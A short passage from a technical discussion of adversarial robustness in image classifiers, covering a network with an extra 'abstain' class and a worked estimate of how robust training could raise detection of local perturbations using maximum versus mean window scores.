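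A single network can also learn both tasks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) describes a classifier with an extra "abstain" class. On an attacked image, either the correct label or "abstain" counts as a success, so the network can learn which images to classify and which to reject without a boundary in ε chosen beforehand.

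None of these experiments tested the combination on local perturbations. In principle, it could help a patch-by-patch detector more than a whole-image one. If robust training forced an attacker to double the size of a local change, the change's noise energy would quadruple. In the 32-window model, a rise of 1 in one window's score would become a rise of 4. At a 5% false alarm rate per image, the detection rate would increase from 7% to 86% using the maximum window score, but only from 7% to 17% using the mean.
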